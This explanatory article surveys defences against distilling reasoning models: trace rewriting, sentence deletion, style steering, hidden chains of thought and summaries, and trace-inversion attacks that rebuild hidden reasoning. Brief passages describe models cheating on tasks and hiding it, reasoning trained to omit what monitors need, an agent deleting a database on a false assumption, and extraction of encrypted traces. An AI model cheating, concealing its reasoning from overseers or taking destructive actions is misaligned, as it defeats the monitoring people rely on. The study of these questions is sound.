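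The alternative was gradient-based rewriting, which, like ADS, aims at a proxy student's loss. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding $e$. The method repeatedly nudges the embeddings of a finished trace in the direction that raises the proxy's loss $L$:

$$e\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\big(e+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e L)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps each embedding within distance $\epsilon$ of the original. After ten steps, the method replaces every altered embedding with the nearest real token. It does not change the final answer.

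The instruction worked much better. On GSM8K, it lowered the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Llama student from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's accuracy rose by about three points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, students' accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing, while the teacher's rose by as much as 34.7%.

The teacher's gains come from an unusual pairing. The rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, and it corrected mistakes by a teacher with seven billion. A provider protecting its best model has no stronger one to do this. Tests with the same model in both roles are more realistic:

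| Teacher and rewriter | Teacher, before | Teacher, after | Student, ordinary traces | Student, rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 88.8 | 88.1 | 57.7 | 30.2 |
| 120 billion weights | 93.5 | 93.3 | 54.5 | 19.9 |

On accuracy alone, these would be the best results of any defence so far, since the student loses 27 to 35 points and the teacher less than one. But Allouah and colleagues examined the 5,231 GSM8K traces that Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had published for their best instruction, and found that rewriting had cut the median length from 240 words to two. The rewrites had five words or fewer in 72% of cases, and their median length was 27 characters, enough for a short formula but not for an explanation.

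If the students trained on these traces, the defence on GSM8K worked mainly by removing the reasoning. Two other results from Ma, Yeoh and colleagues fit this explanation. The same Llama student scored 5.2% when it trained on final answers alone, close to its 8.6% with rewritten traces. When the researchers told the teacher to use the dense technical style from the start, with no separate rewrite, students' scores fell by less than three points. Difficult vocabulary therefore probably did not cause the larger drop, although the small teacher may have followed the instruction badly.

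This would also explain why a plain instruction worked better than the gradient method, a question that Ma, Yeoh and colleagues leave open. The gradient method swaps tokens one for one, so most of the working remains, whereas a language model told to rewrite a trace can drop all of it.

The objection may not apply to every benchmark. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had a language model grade 150 rewritten MATH traces for coherence, naturalness and readability. The rewrites averaged 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the originals and 2.71 for ADS. Students trained on the MATH rewrites still did badly, and one Qwen model fell from 44.2% to 13.7%. Training on bare answers gave 10.4%, so if the rewrites are as readable as the grades suggest, readable traces can teach little more than bare answers. That would be a remarkable result, but the grades need to be checked with human readers.

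### Deleting a few influential sentences

Hartman and colleagues start from the copier's reaction. A copier who notices damaged traces can filter them or ask again, so they argue that a defence should also be hard to detect. They express this as a game:

$$\max_{D\in\mathcal B}\ \min_{A\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E\big[L(A(D))\big]$$

The provider chooses the outputs $D$, the copier chooses a training procedure $A$, and $L$ is the loss of the resulting student. The set $\mathcal B$ contains only outputs that are hard to tell from the teacher's ordinary ones. The game of Allouah and colleagues limits the outputs in a similar way, but does so to keep them useful. The copier also has more options here than in that game, because $\mathcal F$ can include any processing of the data, not just reweighting.

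Hartman and colleagues don't solve this game. They use it to argue for a few well-chosen changes, by analogy with attacks that fool an image classifier by altering a single pixel. Their targets are "thought anchors", a term from Bogdan and colleagues (2025) for sentences that have an unusually strong influence on the rest of a trace. The method, called TARS, works as follows:

1. Run the teacher on sample traces and examine its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text it draws on. Keep the 32 heads that focus most sharply on a few distant sentences.
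2. Score each sentence by the attention it receives through those heads from sentences more than four places later.
3. Label the sentences by function, using keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively".
4. Delete up to $k$ sentences, beginning with expressions of uncertainty, then plans, then self-checks. Within each group, delete the highest-scoring sentences first. Always keep the statement of the problem and the final answer.

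The method assumes that a student comes to rely on the same sentences as its teacher. To check this, the team ranked the sentences in 128 traces by each model's attention to them. On MATH, the correlation between the two models' rankings rose from 0.70 before the student's training to 0.78 afterwards. On MMLU, it rose from 0.67 to 0.71. Distillation increased the agreement, but most of it existed before training.

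On MATH, student accuracy generally fell as $k$ rose, and deleting random sentences lowered it much less. With ten deletions, a trace lost 22% of its tokens and a one-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 11.9%. ADS lowered the same student's accuracy more, but it also made the teacher's answers less accurate. TARS can't affect the teacher's accuracy because it edits the reasoning after the teacher has finished.

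Asking the same question several times had helped this student a little against ADS, but it did not help against TARS. A copier who asked four times and kept the longest correct reply still got a student that scored 11.9%. This makes sense, since every reply is missing the same kinds of sentence.

The protection depends heavily on the task. On MMLU-Pro, TARS had no effect on any of three students. It also made no meaningful difference on MATH to a small Llama student that had scored poorly on that benchmark even with ordinary traces. DistillGuard, a separate evaluation of defences by Jiang (2026), also found that their effect varies by task.

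TARS is also not always hard to detect. A language model graded the MATH traces 4.62 out of 5 before deletion, 4.05 after ten deletions and 2.56 after thirty. On GSM8K, where solutions are shorter, ten deletions lowered the grade from 4.89 to 3.12 and fifteen lowered it to 1.73. TARS is more noticeable than ADS when measured by perplexity, a common measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Ten deletions raised perplexity on MATH by 46%, while ADS raised it by at most 7%. A copier could compute perplexity with any small open model, but would need some ordinary traces for comparison.

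Hartman and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far deletions can shift the distribution of traces:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\le k\,m\,\log\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Here $m$ is the number of previous tokens the model uses, and $\gamma$ is the lowest probability it gives any token. The limit grows in proportion to the number of deletions, but it is too loose to reassure a provider. If a trace of 1,000 tokens has ten deletions and $m$ exceeds 100, the limit is as loose as if every token were affected. Current models use far more than 100 previous tokens.

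### Steering the style for suspected copiers

Editing a finished trace makes the user wait. Ngo and Chattopadhyay avoid this delay by changing the style while the teacher writes. They use a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state to shift its text toward a chosen style.

To make one, they had the teacher answer 200 problems twice, once normally and once with instructions to use a particular style. They averaged the internal state $a$ at a given layer over all the tokens in each reply, then took the average difference between styled and plain replies:

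$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\bar a_i^{\,\text{styled}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{plain}}\big)$$

When the defence is on, the software changes the internal state $x$ at each token to

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\|x\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Each push was 3 to 10% of the size of the state (strength $\alpha$ between 0.03 and 0.1). The software stopped pushing after 50 to 150 tokens so that the model could finish the problem normally. Without this limit, one style made the model ramble endlessly and never give an answer.

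There are four styles:

- **Scratchpad** consists of informal running notes that never go back over a step.
- **Distractor** opens with an unrelated subject before turning to the problem.
- **Dead end** reaches a wrong answer, retracts it and starts again.
- **Jargon** uses dense technical language.

A secret key, combined with details such as the user's ID and the time, selects a style for each request from a flagged account. The same prompt can therefore produce different styles, which is meant to stop a copier from learning to recognise a single pattern. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not test this against a copier who repeats prompts. Such a copier might benefit from the switching by keeping the plainest of several replies.

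Steering is harder for a user to override than a written instruction to the teacher. When the researchers prompted the teacher to use jargon, a user's demand for plain English cancelled the instruction, but the same demand did not remove the jargon from a steered model's output.

With Gemma 3 12B as the teacher and a mixture of all four styles, three students lost roughly 9 to 11% on GSM8K, and the strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost 6 to 7%. Losses on MATH were similar, and those on two sets of multiple-choice questions were much smaller. The teacher's accuracy hardly changed. Computing all the vectors took under five minutes, and a test batch took 18% longer to generate than with the undefended teacher.

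Some styles did much more harm than the mixture. The distractor style alone lowered one student's GSM8K accuracy by as much as 32%. On MATH, dead end was the worst style for most students, but scratchpad was the worst for Llama. Since dead end requires backtracking and scratchpad forbids it, students don't seem to benefit from backtracking as such. A dead end written for show probably teaches them to begin with a wrong answer rather than to catch a real mistake.

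No customer would want these replies. In one example of the distractor style, the reply to a question about babysitting pay is a reflection on geological time. The provider therefore has to reserve steering for accounts it already suspects. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that a detector exists and don't study how often it would be wrong.

They simulated undetected copying by steering only some of the replies in the training set. Students did about as well as with ordinary replies when half or fewer were steered, and their performance dropped markedly only at 75%. A copier that collects half its data through undetected accounts would therefore get a student almost as good as one trained on ordinary replies. The campaigns that Anthropic described used about 24,000 accounts, so it is quite plausible that detection would miss some of them.

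False alarms could be just as serious. Suppose 1% of accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 accounts, it would flag 90 copiers and 99 honest customers, so more than half of the people receiving spoiled replies would be honest customers.

### Repairing a rewritten trace

A copier can also run the traces through its own language model before training on them, or continue training with RL afterwards. The table shows which countermeasures the researchers tried against each defence.

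| Defence | Paraphrasing or rewriting | Asking again or reweighting | Later RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PART | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Instruction-based rewriting | Paraphrasing tool made students worse | Extra weight on key steps made students worse | Not tested |
| TARS | Not tested | Asking again did not help | Not tested |
| Style steering | Paraphrasing tool failed, language model succeeded | Not tested | Not tested |

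The paraphrasing tools were a weak test of the defences. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues used one that works on single sentences, and no tool of that kind could rebuild a solution from two words. The language model that succeeded against steering was told only to remove irrelevant material and write plainly, with no description of the four styles. After it rewrote them, the distractor, dead-end and jargon traces were especially good training data. Ngo and Chattopadhyay attribute this to the traces' length, which gave the rewriter more detail to work with.

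That result is a bad sign for PART, because any information a rewrite keeps for readers is also available to the copier's language model. PART preserves close matches for about 91% of the original text, and a copier could easily write an instruction to put each conclusion back after its working. TARS removes more, but many of the missing sentences are general plans and checks that another model could supply. The two-word traces are the hardest to repair, but they are also useless to a reader.

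Later RL could undo the protection from PART and TARS in another way. Both remove examples of self-correction, but RL can teach self-correction without examples by rewarding correct answers, as it did for R1-Zero. Experiments that combined ADS with RL had mixed results, so RL might or might not help a student trained on PART or TARS traces.

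## Hiding the chain of thought, from OpenAI's o1 onward

A copier can't filter or repair a reasoning trace it never receives. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold their models' full traces and give customers at most a summary. OpenAI started doing this in September 2024, and Google and Anthropic had followed by the end of May 2025.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-4o solved 9%. ChatGPT users of the early version saw a model-written summary of its reasoning, while developers using the API saw only the answer.

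OpenAI gave its reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought in the model's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning, but it explained only the last in any detail. Reading the reasoning could reveal whether a model is manipulating users, but only if the model is free to write down what it is doing. If OpenAI trained the reasoning to follow its policies or please readers, the model might learn to leave out the passages a monitor needs. OpenAI therefore said that it could not train the reasoning in that way, and that it did not want users to see the untrained reasoning.

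This is a good reason not to polish the reasoning, but a weaker reason to hide it. A company willing to tolerate some embarrassing text could publish the reasoning unaltered. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them. It said this made the model harder to trick. On one test of resistance to such tricks, o1-preview scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.22. Teaching a model to reason about safety rules is hard to reconcile with keeping its reasoning free of policy training, and OpenAI did not explain how the two are compatible.

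OpenAI did not explain "competitive advantage" either. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024), a software developer, took the phrase to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on reasoning it had paid to develop. Willison called the decision to hide the chain of thought a big step backwards for people who build on these models.

OpenAI conceded that hiding the chain of thought had disadvantages. To partly make up for them, it taught the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. It also included a few sample traces from o1-preview in the announcement.

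### Google and Anthropic follow

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek showed users the whole trace when it released R1 in January 2025. Hiding the trace would have given DeepSeek less protection, because anyone could download the model and read its full output. In February, OpenAI began showing longer summaries in ChatGPT for o3-mini, a small successor to o1, but still hid the raw trace.

Google had removed Gemini's raw reasoning from the API but still let developers read it in AI Studio, its website for trying out models. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* calls this access a key advantage of Gemini 2.5 Pro over OpenAI's models. On 20 May 2025, at its annual developer conference, Google added reasoning summaries to the API, but in AI Studio it replaced the raw text that developers relied on with summaries.

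Anthropic switched to summaries two days later, when it released Claude 4. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had returned its reasoning in full. *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's documentation from that period, promised a summary to every customer who turned reasoning on.

Anthropic has since gone further. According to its current documentation, *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return a summary of their reasoning unless the customer opts out. From Opus 4.7 onward, models return no reasoning text unless the customer requests it.

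### What customers receive in late 2026

None of the three companies now returns reasoning text through its API by default, and none offers the raw trace on request. The table compares one model from each company's current guide.

| | Reasoning text by default | On request | Can the customer turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None | Summary | No, but the model may skip it on simple requests |
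| GPT-5.5 | None | Summary | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None | Summary | No, "low" is the lowest setting |

The entries for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, and those for Gemini come from Google's developer guide. OpenAI has since released newer models and was still tightening the protection of their reasoning in November 2026. A company may have to verify its identity before it can receive summaries from OpenAI's latest models.

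Anthropic has begun testing another option for agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Customers can ask for only the short progress updates that some models write between tool uses, without a summary of the rest of the reasoning. In one sample update, the model writes that it has found a bug in how a program retries requests and is about to edit a file. A customer can learn from this what the agent is doing, but little about the alternatives it considered.

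All three companies charge for the full reasoning, whether the customer sees a summary or nothing. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens separately. Anthropic warns customers that the billed total won't match the text they receive.

### How a summary is made and what it leaves out

A model's reasoning is ordinary text. *What is reasoning*, a developer's essay from August 2026, describes how OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, writes one special marker before its reasoning and another before its answer. Software uses these markers to send the reasoning and the answer to different places.

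At Anthropic, a second model summarises the reasoning while the first is still working, and the first model does not receive the summary. Google also sends its summaries in instalments as the reasoning proceeds. A provider can also return the hidden reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer cannot read but sends back with a later request so that the model can continue from it.

A summary of the reasoning can be nearly complete when the problem is short. Anthropic's documentation includes a request for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, and the sample summary shows all three divisions needed to reach 21. OpenAI's sample summary is less informative. The model names the capital of France in a six-word answer, and the summary of nearly 80 words is mostly about keeping that answer brief and perhaps adding a hint of Parisian charm.

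For longer tasks, the best evidence of what summaries omit comes from people who had used both versions of Gemini. In a forum thread that began on the day of the change, developers listed things they could no longer see:

- how the model had interpreted the request, which helped them correct a misunderstanding in the next prompt
- failed attempts and loops, which told them when to delete old text from a long conversation
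- blunt judgements, such as a note that the user was wrong but that it would be better to stay polite

Some of these passages are of the kind that PART and TARS remove from a trace to make it less useful to a student model. The summaries therefore leave out reasoning that might help someone distil the model, but that developers also used.

Sometimes the model returns no summary. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported that o3 returned none even when they asked for a detailed one. One reply said this was known and expected for some requests, particularly those that gave the model tools. *Gemini 생각*, the Korean edition of a Google guide, notes that a summary may be empty if the model did too little reasoning or was working with images.

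### Stated reasons and inferred ones

In May 2025, Google presented its switch from raw thoughts to summaries as a product design decision. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied to complaints in the thread *Massive Regression*. He wrote that very few people read the raw thoughts in the Gemini app, so summaries made for a better product there. He also called the summaries "purely cosmetic", since the model still reasoned in full. He did not mention distillation, but one developer in the thread guessed that it was the main reason for the switch. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that competitors could use raw traces for distillation.

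Anthropic says in its documentation that the purpose of its summaries is "preventing misuse", but does not define misuse. Distillation is probably a large part of it. Anthropic later accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's traces, and Anthropic's API now has a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction". Libon and colleagues count summarising as a distillation defence. They also report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, revealed a mechanism that summarises the reasoning between tool calls.

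Anthropic gives a different reason, speed, for sending no summary at all. The model still has to finish its reasoning, but the server can skip sending it and start sending the answer sooner.

In September 2026, OpenAI said explicitly in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that extracted reasoning could help others reproduce a model's capabilities. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, presented protecting exact traces as a cybersecurity matter. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that student models learned more about programming and defensive security from exact traces than from high-level summaries, and that the same skills can help attackers.

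Kambhampati suggested to VentureBeat that OpenAI may have hidden o1's reasoning because it realised people would notice how incoherent the reasoning was. He said that R1 had produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. His explanation is speculation, though it fits OpenAI's statement that it did not want users to see unaligned reasoning.

Speed and readability are reasons to make a summary the default, or to send nothing unless a customer asks, but they don't explain why a developer who wants the raw text and would accept the delay can't buy it. Concern about copying explains that, and so does concern about what the text might contain.

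### Harder debugging

Ji_LingXuan opened the thread *Massive Regression* by calling Google's change a "fundamental downgrade", and 107 people marked their agreement. In the replies, one developer needed to confirm that Gemini was following a long set of custom instructions and could no longer tell. Another used to spot misunderstandings in the trace but now discovered them only after several rounds of failed corrections, which used more tokens than before. At least one person cancelled a subscription, and one wrote that R1 had become more valuable to them than Gemini.

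These complaints came from people who felt strongly enough to post, and none of them measured how much longer their work took. Several also mistakenly thought that the summaries had made Gemini's answers worse. Kilpatrick pointed out that the API had gone without raw thoughts for months, and that Google produced the summary after the reasoning.

Google's staff accepted the central complaint, however. In the same thread, they conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions, and that they should have given more warning. Kilpatrick said Google could explore restoring raw thoughts in AI Studio, and that he could imagine them becoming a "critical requirement" as models did more of their work during reasoning. A year and a half later, Google still offers developers only summaries, according to its developer guide.

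Kambhampati doubts that the loss is as serious as it seems. A trace can look like a person's rough working without reliably showing how the model reached its answer. He and his co-authors cite experiments in which models trained on false traces with correct results learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully chosen ones. If that held generally, raw traces would be a poor guide for debugging, but hiding them from copiers would also be harder to justify, because the quality of the reasoning would matter little for training a student model.

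A reasoning trace can still help developers even if parts of it are misleading. If it shows the model misreading a file name, for example, the developer can fix the prompt and see whether the answer improves.

### Paying for tokens no customer can count

Reasoning often accounts for most of what a customer pays. A sample response in OpenAI's guide uses 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer can read the other 162, about 14% of the output they pay for. In *Question about requesting thoughts in response*, a post on Google's forum, a developer put thinking at about 70% of their Gemini 2.5 Pro charges.

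If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, OpenAI charges for the reasoning and returns no visible answer. The company advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting.

When Anthropic switched to showing summaries of its models' reasoning, Willison called its policy of charging for the full reasoning "frustrating". The charge is reasonable, because the provider has to run the model for every hidden token. But a developer on Google's forum pointed out that nobody outside the company can verify the token count when the reasoning is hidden.

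Customers can roughly check a bill for hidden reasoning tokens against the response time. If a model is known to write about 100 tokens a second, a bill for 9,000 reasoning tokens on a reply that took 20 seconds would be suspicious. Customers can also check the size of an encrypted reasoning block, which should grow with the amount of text inside it if the provider doesn't compress or pad it. Both checks would catch only crude overcharging, and a dishonest provider could evade them by slowing its replies or enlarging the blocks.

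Cryptography could support a better audit without releasing whole traces. The provider would compute a fingerprint of each reasoning token together with a random number, so that nobody could guess the token from the fingerprint. It would combine these fingerprints into one and send that with the bill. An independent auditor could pick positions at random and ask to see the tokens there. The provider couldn't substitute other tokens at that stage because they wouldn't match the combined fingerprint.

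If a fraction $f$ of the billed tokens were meaningless padding, an auditor who checked $n$ random positions would find at least one with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If one token in ten were padding, 30 checks would expose it about 96% of the time. In a trace of 9,000 tokens, the auditor would see only those 30 tokens, or 0.33% of the text, which would be almost useless for distillation.

In practice the auditor would need to see some of the text around each token to judge whether it belonged there. A provider could also pad a trace with plausible but needless rechecking, which no such test would catch. Even without deliberate padding, a model that reasons for longer than it needs to earns its provider more money, and a customer who can't read the trace can't tell useful checking from wasted words. The customer can lower the effort setting and see whether the answers get worse, but this tests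 the model's average behaviour, not whether the reasoning charged for on a particular bill was needed.

### Monitoring by the provider alone

Hiding the reasoning matters more when a model acts for its user. O'Shei argues that the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If less of it is visible, a customer may learn of a mistake only after the agent has done something destructive. He accepts that reasoning isn't always reliable, and he gives no examples of accidents that a visible trace would have prevented.

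OpenAI itself wrote in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. It had earlier given the example of a model that writes 10,000 lines of complex code. A person can't realistically check all of it for signs that the model cheated on its task, but the model may reveal the cheating in its reasoning. Customers who receive only the code and a summary of the reasoning have to rely on the less effective method.

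OpenAI's reply is its original argument for o1, that reasoning nobody outside the company sees can stay candid, and that the company can monitor it on everyone's behalf. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI now describes this monitoring as one of several layers of protection. The argument has some merit. A provider can run the same monitor over every customer's traffic, while most customers would never read the traces of an agent that works all day. If providers had to publish the reasoning, they would also be under pressure to make it presentable, which might make it less honest.

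But the provider doesn't know everything the customer knows. Suppose an agent plans to delete an old database because it has concluded that nobody uses it. The provider's monitor may classify this as routine maintenance, but the customer would know that the database held last month's invoices. Reading the plan in advance would let the customer stop it, but a summary might leave out the assumption the plan depended on.

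The customer also has to trust two models instead of one. If a summary describes a careful check, the customer can't tell whether the reasoning model checked carefully or the summarising model exaggerated. The customer can reject a summary that conflicts with the agent's actions or final answer, but agreement is weaker evidence, because a fluent summary of bad reasoning can still match the answer.

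Outside researchers have the same difficulty checking the companies' broader claims. They can test how often a model gives wrong answers or misuses a tool, and they can study full traces from open models such as R1. But they can't tell from a summary whether a closed model's reasoning is candid, whether the company has trained it to look harmless, or how often the internal monitor misses something. Checking any of these requires access to the hidden text, which only the provider can grant.

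## What reasoning summaries still give away

A provider that hides its model's reasoning still has to release the answer, and usually offers a summary too. A second model can often expand these into a plausible full trace, and a copier can train a student model on that instead of the real trace. Researchers disagree about how much performance the student loses as a result. In one set of mathematics experiments, the loss almost disappeared after the student went through reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI found a large loss on cybersecurity tasks that remained after RL.

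### Filling in the missing steps

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) includes an example from GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The problem gives two vectors, $a=(1,2)$ and $b=(-3,2)$, and asks for the number $k$ that makes $ka+b$ parallel to $a-3b$. The summary contains little more than a plan to compute both vectors, set them in proportion and solve, but the answer includes all the algebra, down to $k=-1/3$. The expanded trace also restates the question, works out what "opposite direction" means, and checks at the end whether a negative multiple is allowed, none of which a reader would miss.

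Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5.4 mini's hidden reasoning contained any of this, but someone copying the model doesn't need to know. A student model can learn from any trace that reaches the right answer in steps it can follow, and most problems have many such traces. If the real trace includes two wrong methods before the right one, and the expansion includes only the right one, both still show the student how to solve the problem.

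The model that expands the summaries can also be much weaker than the teacher, just as many people can fill in the missing steps of a proof they could never have found.

### Trace inversion

Zhang and colleagues call their method trace inversion. They use traces from a model that shows its reasoning to train a second model, which learns what sort of trace usually leads to a given answer and summary. They then apply this second model to the outputs of a teacher that hides its reasoning.

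Their first target was DeepSeek's R1, whose traces are public, so the team could compare the reconstructions with the originals. The example traces for training came from the smallest of R1's distilled students, which has 1.5 billion weights. The reconstructions averaged 4,972 tokens, 81% of the length of R1's real traces, and scored 53 out of 100 on a measure of shared vocabulary. A model with no special training, given the same answers and summaries, wrote about 1,000 tokens and scored 35. These figures probably overstate how well the method works a little, because the small model that supplied the training examples had learned to reason by copying R1 and already wrote like it.

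The table shows the accuracy of two student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after training on different texts. JEEBench is a set of problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| Training text | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undistilled baseline) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
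| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| The small model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Traces expanded from answers | 66.4 | 29.7 | 44.8 | 16.3 |
| Traces expanded from answers and summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
| R1's real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

R1's real traces helped Qwen most on JEEBench and Llama most on MATH-500. In those two cases, traces expanded from answers and summaries gave the student 52% and 46% of the gain from the real traces. Traces expanded from answers alone gave 9% and 15%. Most of the recovered gain therefore depended on the summaries, so a provider that returned only answers would have been much better protected.

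Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe expansion without summaries as effective, because it generally beat training on the bare answers. For Qwen this is a weak comparison, because training on the answers made it worse at both benchmarks. Expansion from answers worked better when the team trained the expander on traces from R1 itself, but a copier who has those traces has no reason to reconstruct them.

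### The test on a closed model

GPT-5.4 mini is a more realistic target because its traces really are hidden. The team estimated from the reasoning tokens OpenAI billed that a typical summary was about a quarter as long as the full trace. Collecting 10,000 answers with summaries cost $173.

| Training text | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
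| None (undistilled baseline) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Expanded, expander trained on the small model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| Expanded, expander trained on R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| R1's own traces, without GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Distillation on expanded traces raised Llama's MATH-500 score from 42.1% to 52.4%, while distillation on answers and summaries lowered it to 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 36-point gap between the two distilled models, but the gain over the original Llama was about ten points.

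The last row is a bigger problem for the claim that the students stole GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. A copier who has R1 can train on R1's own traces, and on three of the four measures this worked at least as well as using R1 to expand the closed model's outputs. The two teachers are about equally good, so GPT-5.4 mini had little to add. The small model better represents a copier whose best open model is much weaker than the target. Students trained with its help scored 0.2 to 6.2 points above their baselines.

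Larger collections may change this. With 15,000 queries, Qwen scored 80.8% on MATH-500, compared with 72.2% when trained on R1's traces, although the R1 comparison used only 10,000 examples.

Trace inversion also lets copiers get around defences that damage the reasoning. A copier can discard a trace spoiled by antidistillation sampling and expand the answer instead, as long as the answer is right. The weak results from answers alone suggest that this helps only copiers who already have a good open model to build the expander from.

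### Training on what the customer sees

A copier can also skip the expansion and train directly on the visible text, but results vary widely. In the test on GPT-5.4 mini, this cut Qwen's score on MATH-500 from 71.2% to 19.8%. Allouah and colleagues also tried summaries from commercial frontier models and found that even passive students regained "nontrivial capability".

Differences between the student models may explain part of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues used students that were already instruction-tuned and could write out full solutions, so further training could damage that ability. Training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers without summaries also lowered Llama's score on MATH-500 to 13.0%, which suggests that terse text taught these students to skip their working.

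Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, avoid that damage by training the student on the teacher's actions with the reasoning left empty, and penalising it for drifting from text it wrote before training. When they let the student reason again, it reasons in its own style but acts more like the teacher.

In tests on agents with Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, training on the teacher's actions alone raised a student with four billion weights from 7% to 18% on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks in simulated apps. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. With a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and using the summaries that its API returns and no reconstructed traces, the same student rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

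These are large gains from text that any paying customer can request. Hiding Luna's reasoning may still have helped, because training on the exact traces might have improved the student even more.

### Summaries followed by reinforcement learning

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* also tests whether summaries still protect a model when the copier follows distillation with RL. Its method is cruder than trace inversion because it expands the summaries with an ordinary small model that was not trained to do so.

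They began with open models so they had the real traces for comparison. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and the student was the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. A third model summarised the teacher's traces, describing each step and its main results but leaving out the full derivations. The expander was the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, no larger than the student.

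After distillation alone, the student trained on expanded traces did worse than the one trained on full traces. After RL, the two performed almost equally on MATH-500 and Minerva, and both did clearly better than a student trained only with RL. The earlier finding about repeated attempts may explain this. If distillation mainly needs to help the student succeed occasionally, so that RL can reinforce those successes, a rough reconstruction may work as well as the original trace.

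Javaheri and colleagues then repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries the three APIs return. To get full traces from the Claude and GPT models for comparison, they exploited a weakness in how providers return encrypted reasoning. Google had already fixed that weakness in Gemini. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, expanded and full traces again led to similar scores after RL. They expect the same result for Gemini but could not check it without the full traces.

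"Essentially no gap" is less informative if even full traces help the student only a little. For example, if full traces put a student four points ahead of RL alone, expanded summaries that lost a quarter of that benefit would leave it only one point behind a student trained on full traces, a difference that is easy to miss.

The main comparison also leaves out GSM8K because, the team reasons, copiers want help with hard problems. That is sensible, but the team also reports that students sometimes lost more of the skills GSM8K tests when trained on expanded traces than when trained on full ones.

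### OpenAI's comparison on security tasks

OpenAI reported a different result in November 2026, in the publication where it also announced that attempts to extract hidden reasoning now succeed in under 1% of its tests. It had a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra work on programming and defensive cybersecurity, then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries a customer would see and the other on the exact traces. Both students also received a light round of RL.

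The scores below are percentages from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components, and SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test. The students could use up to about 520,000 tokens, weighted by type.

| | Summaries, before RL | Exact traces, before RL | Summaries, after RL | Exact traces, after RL |
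|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

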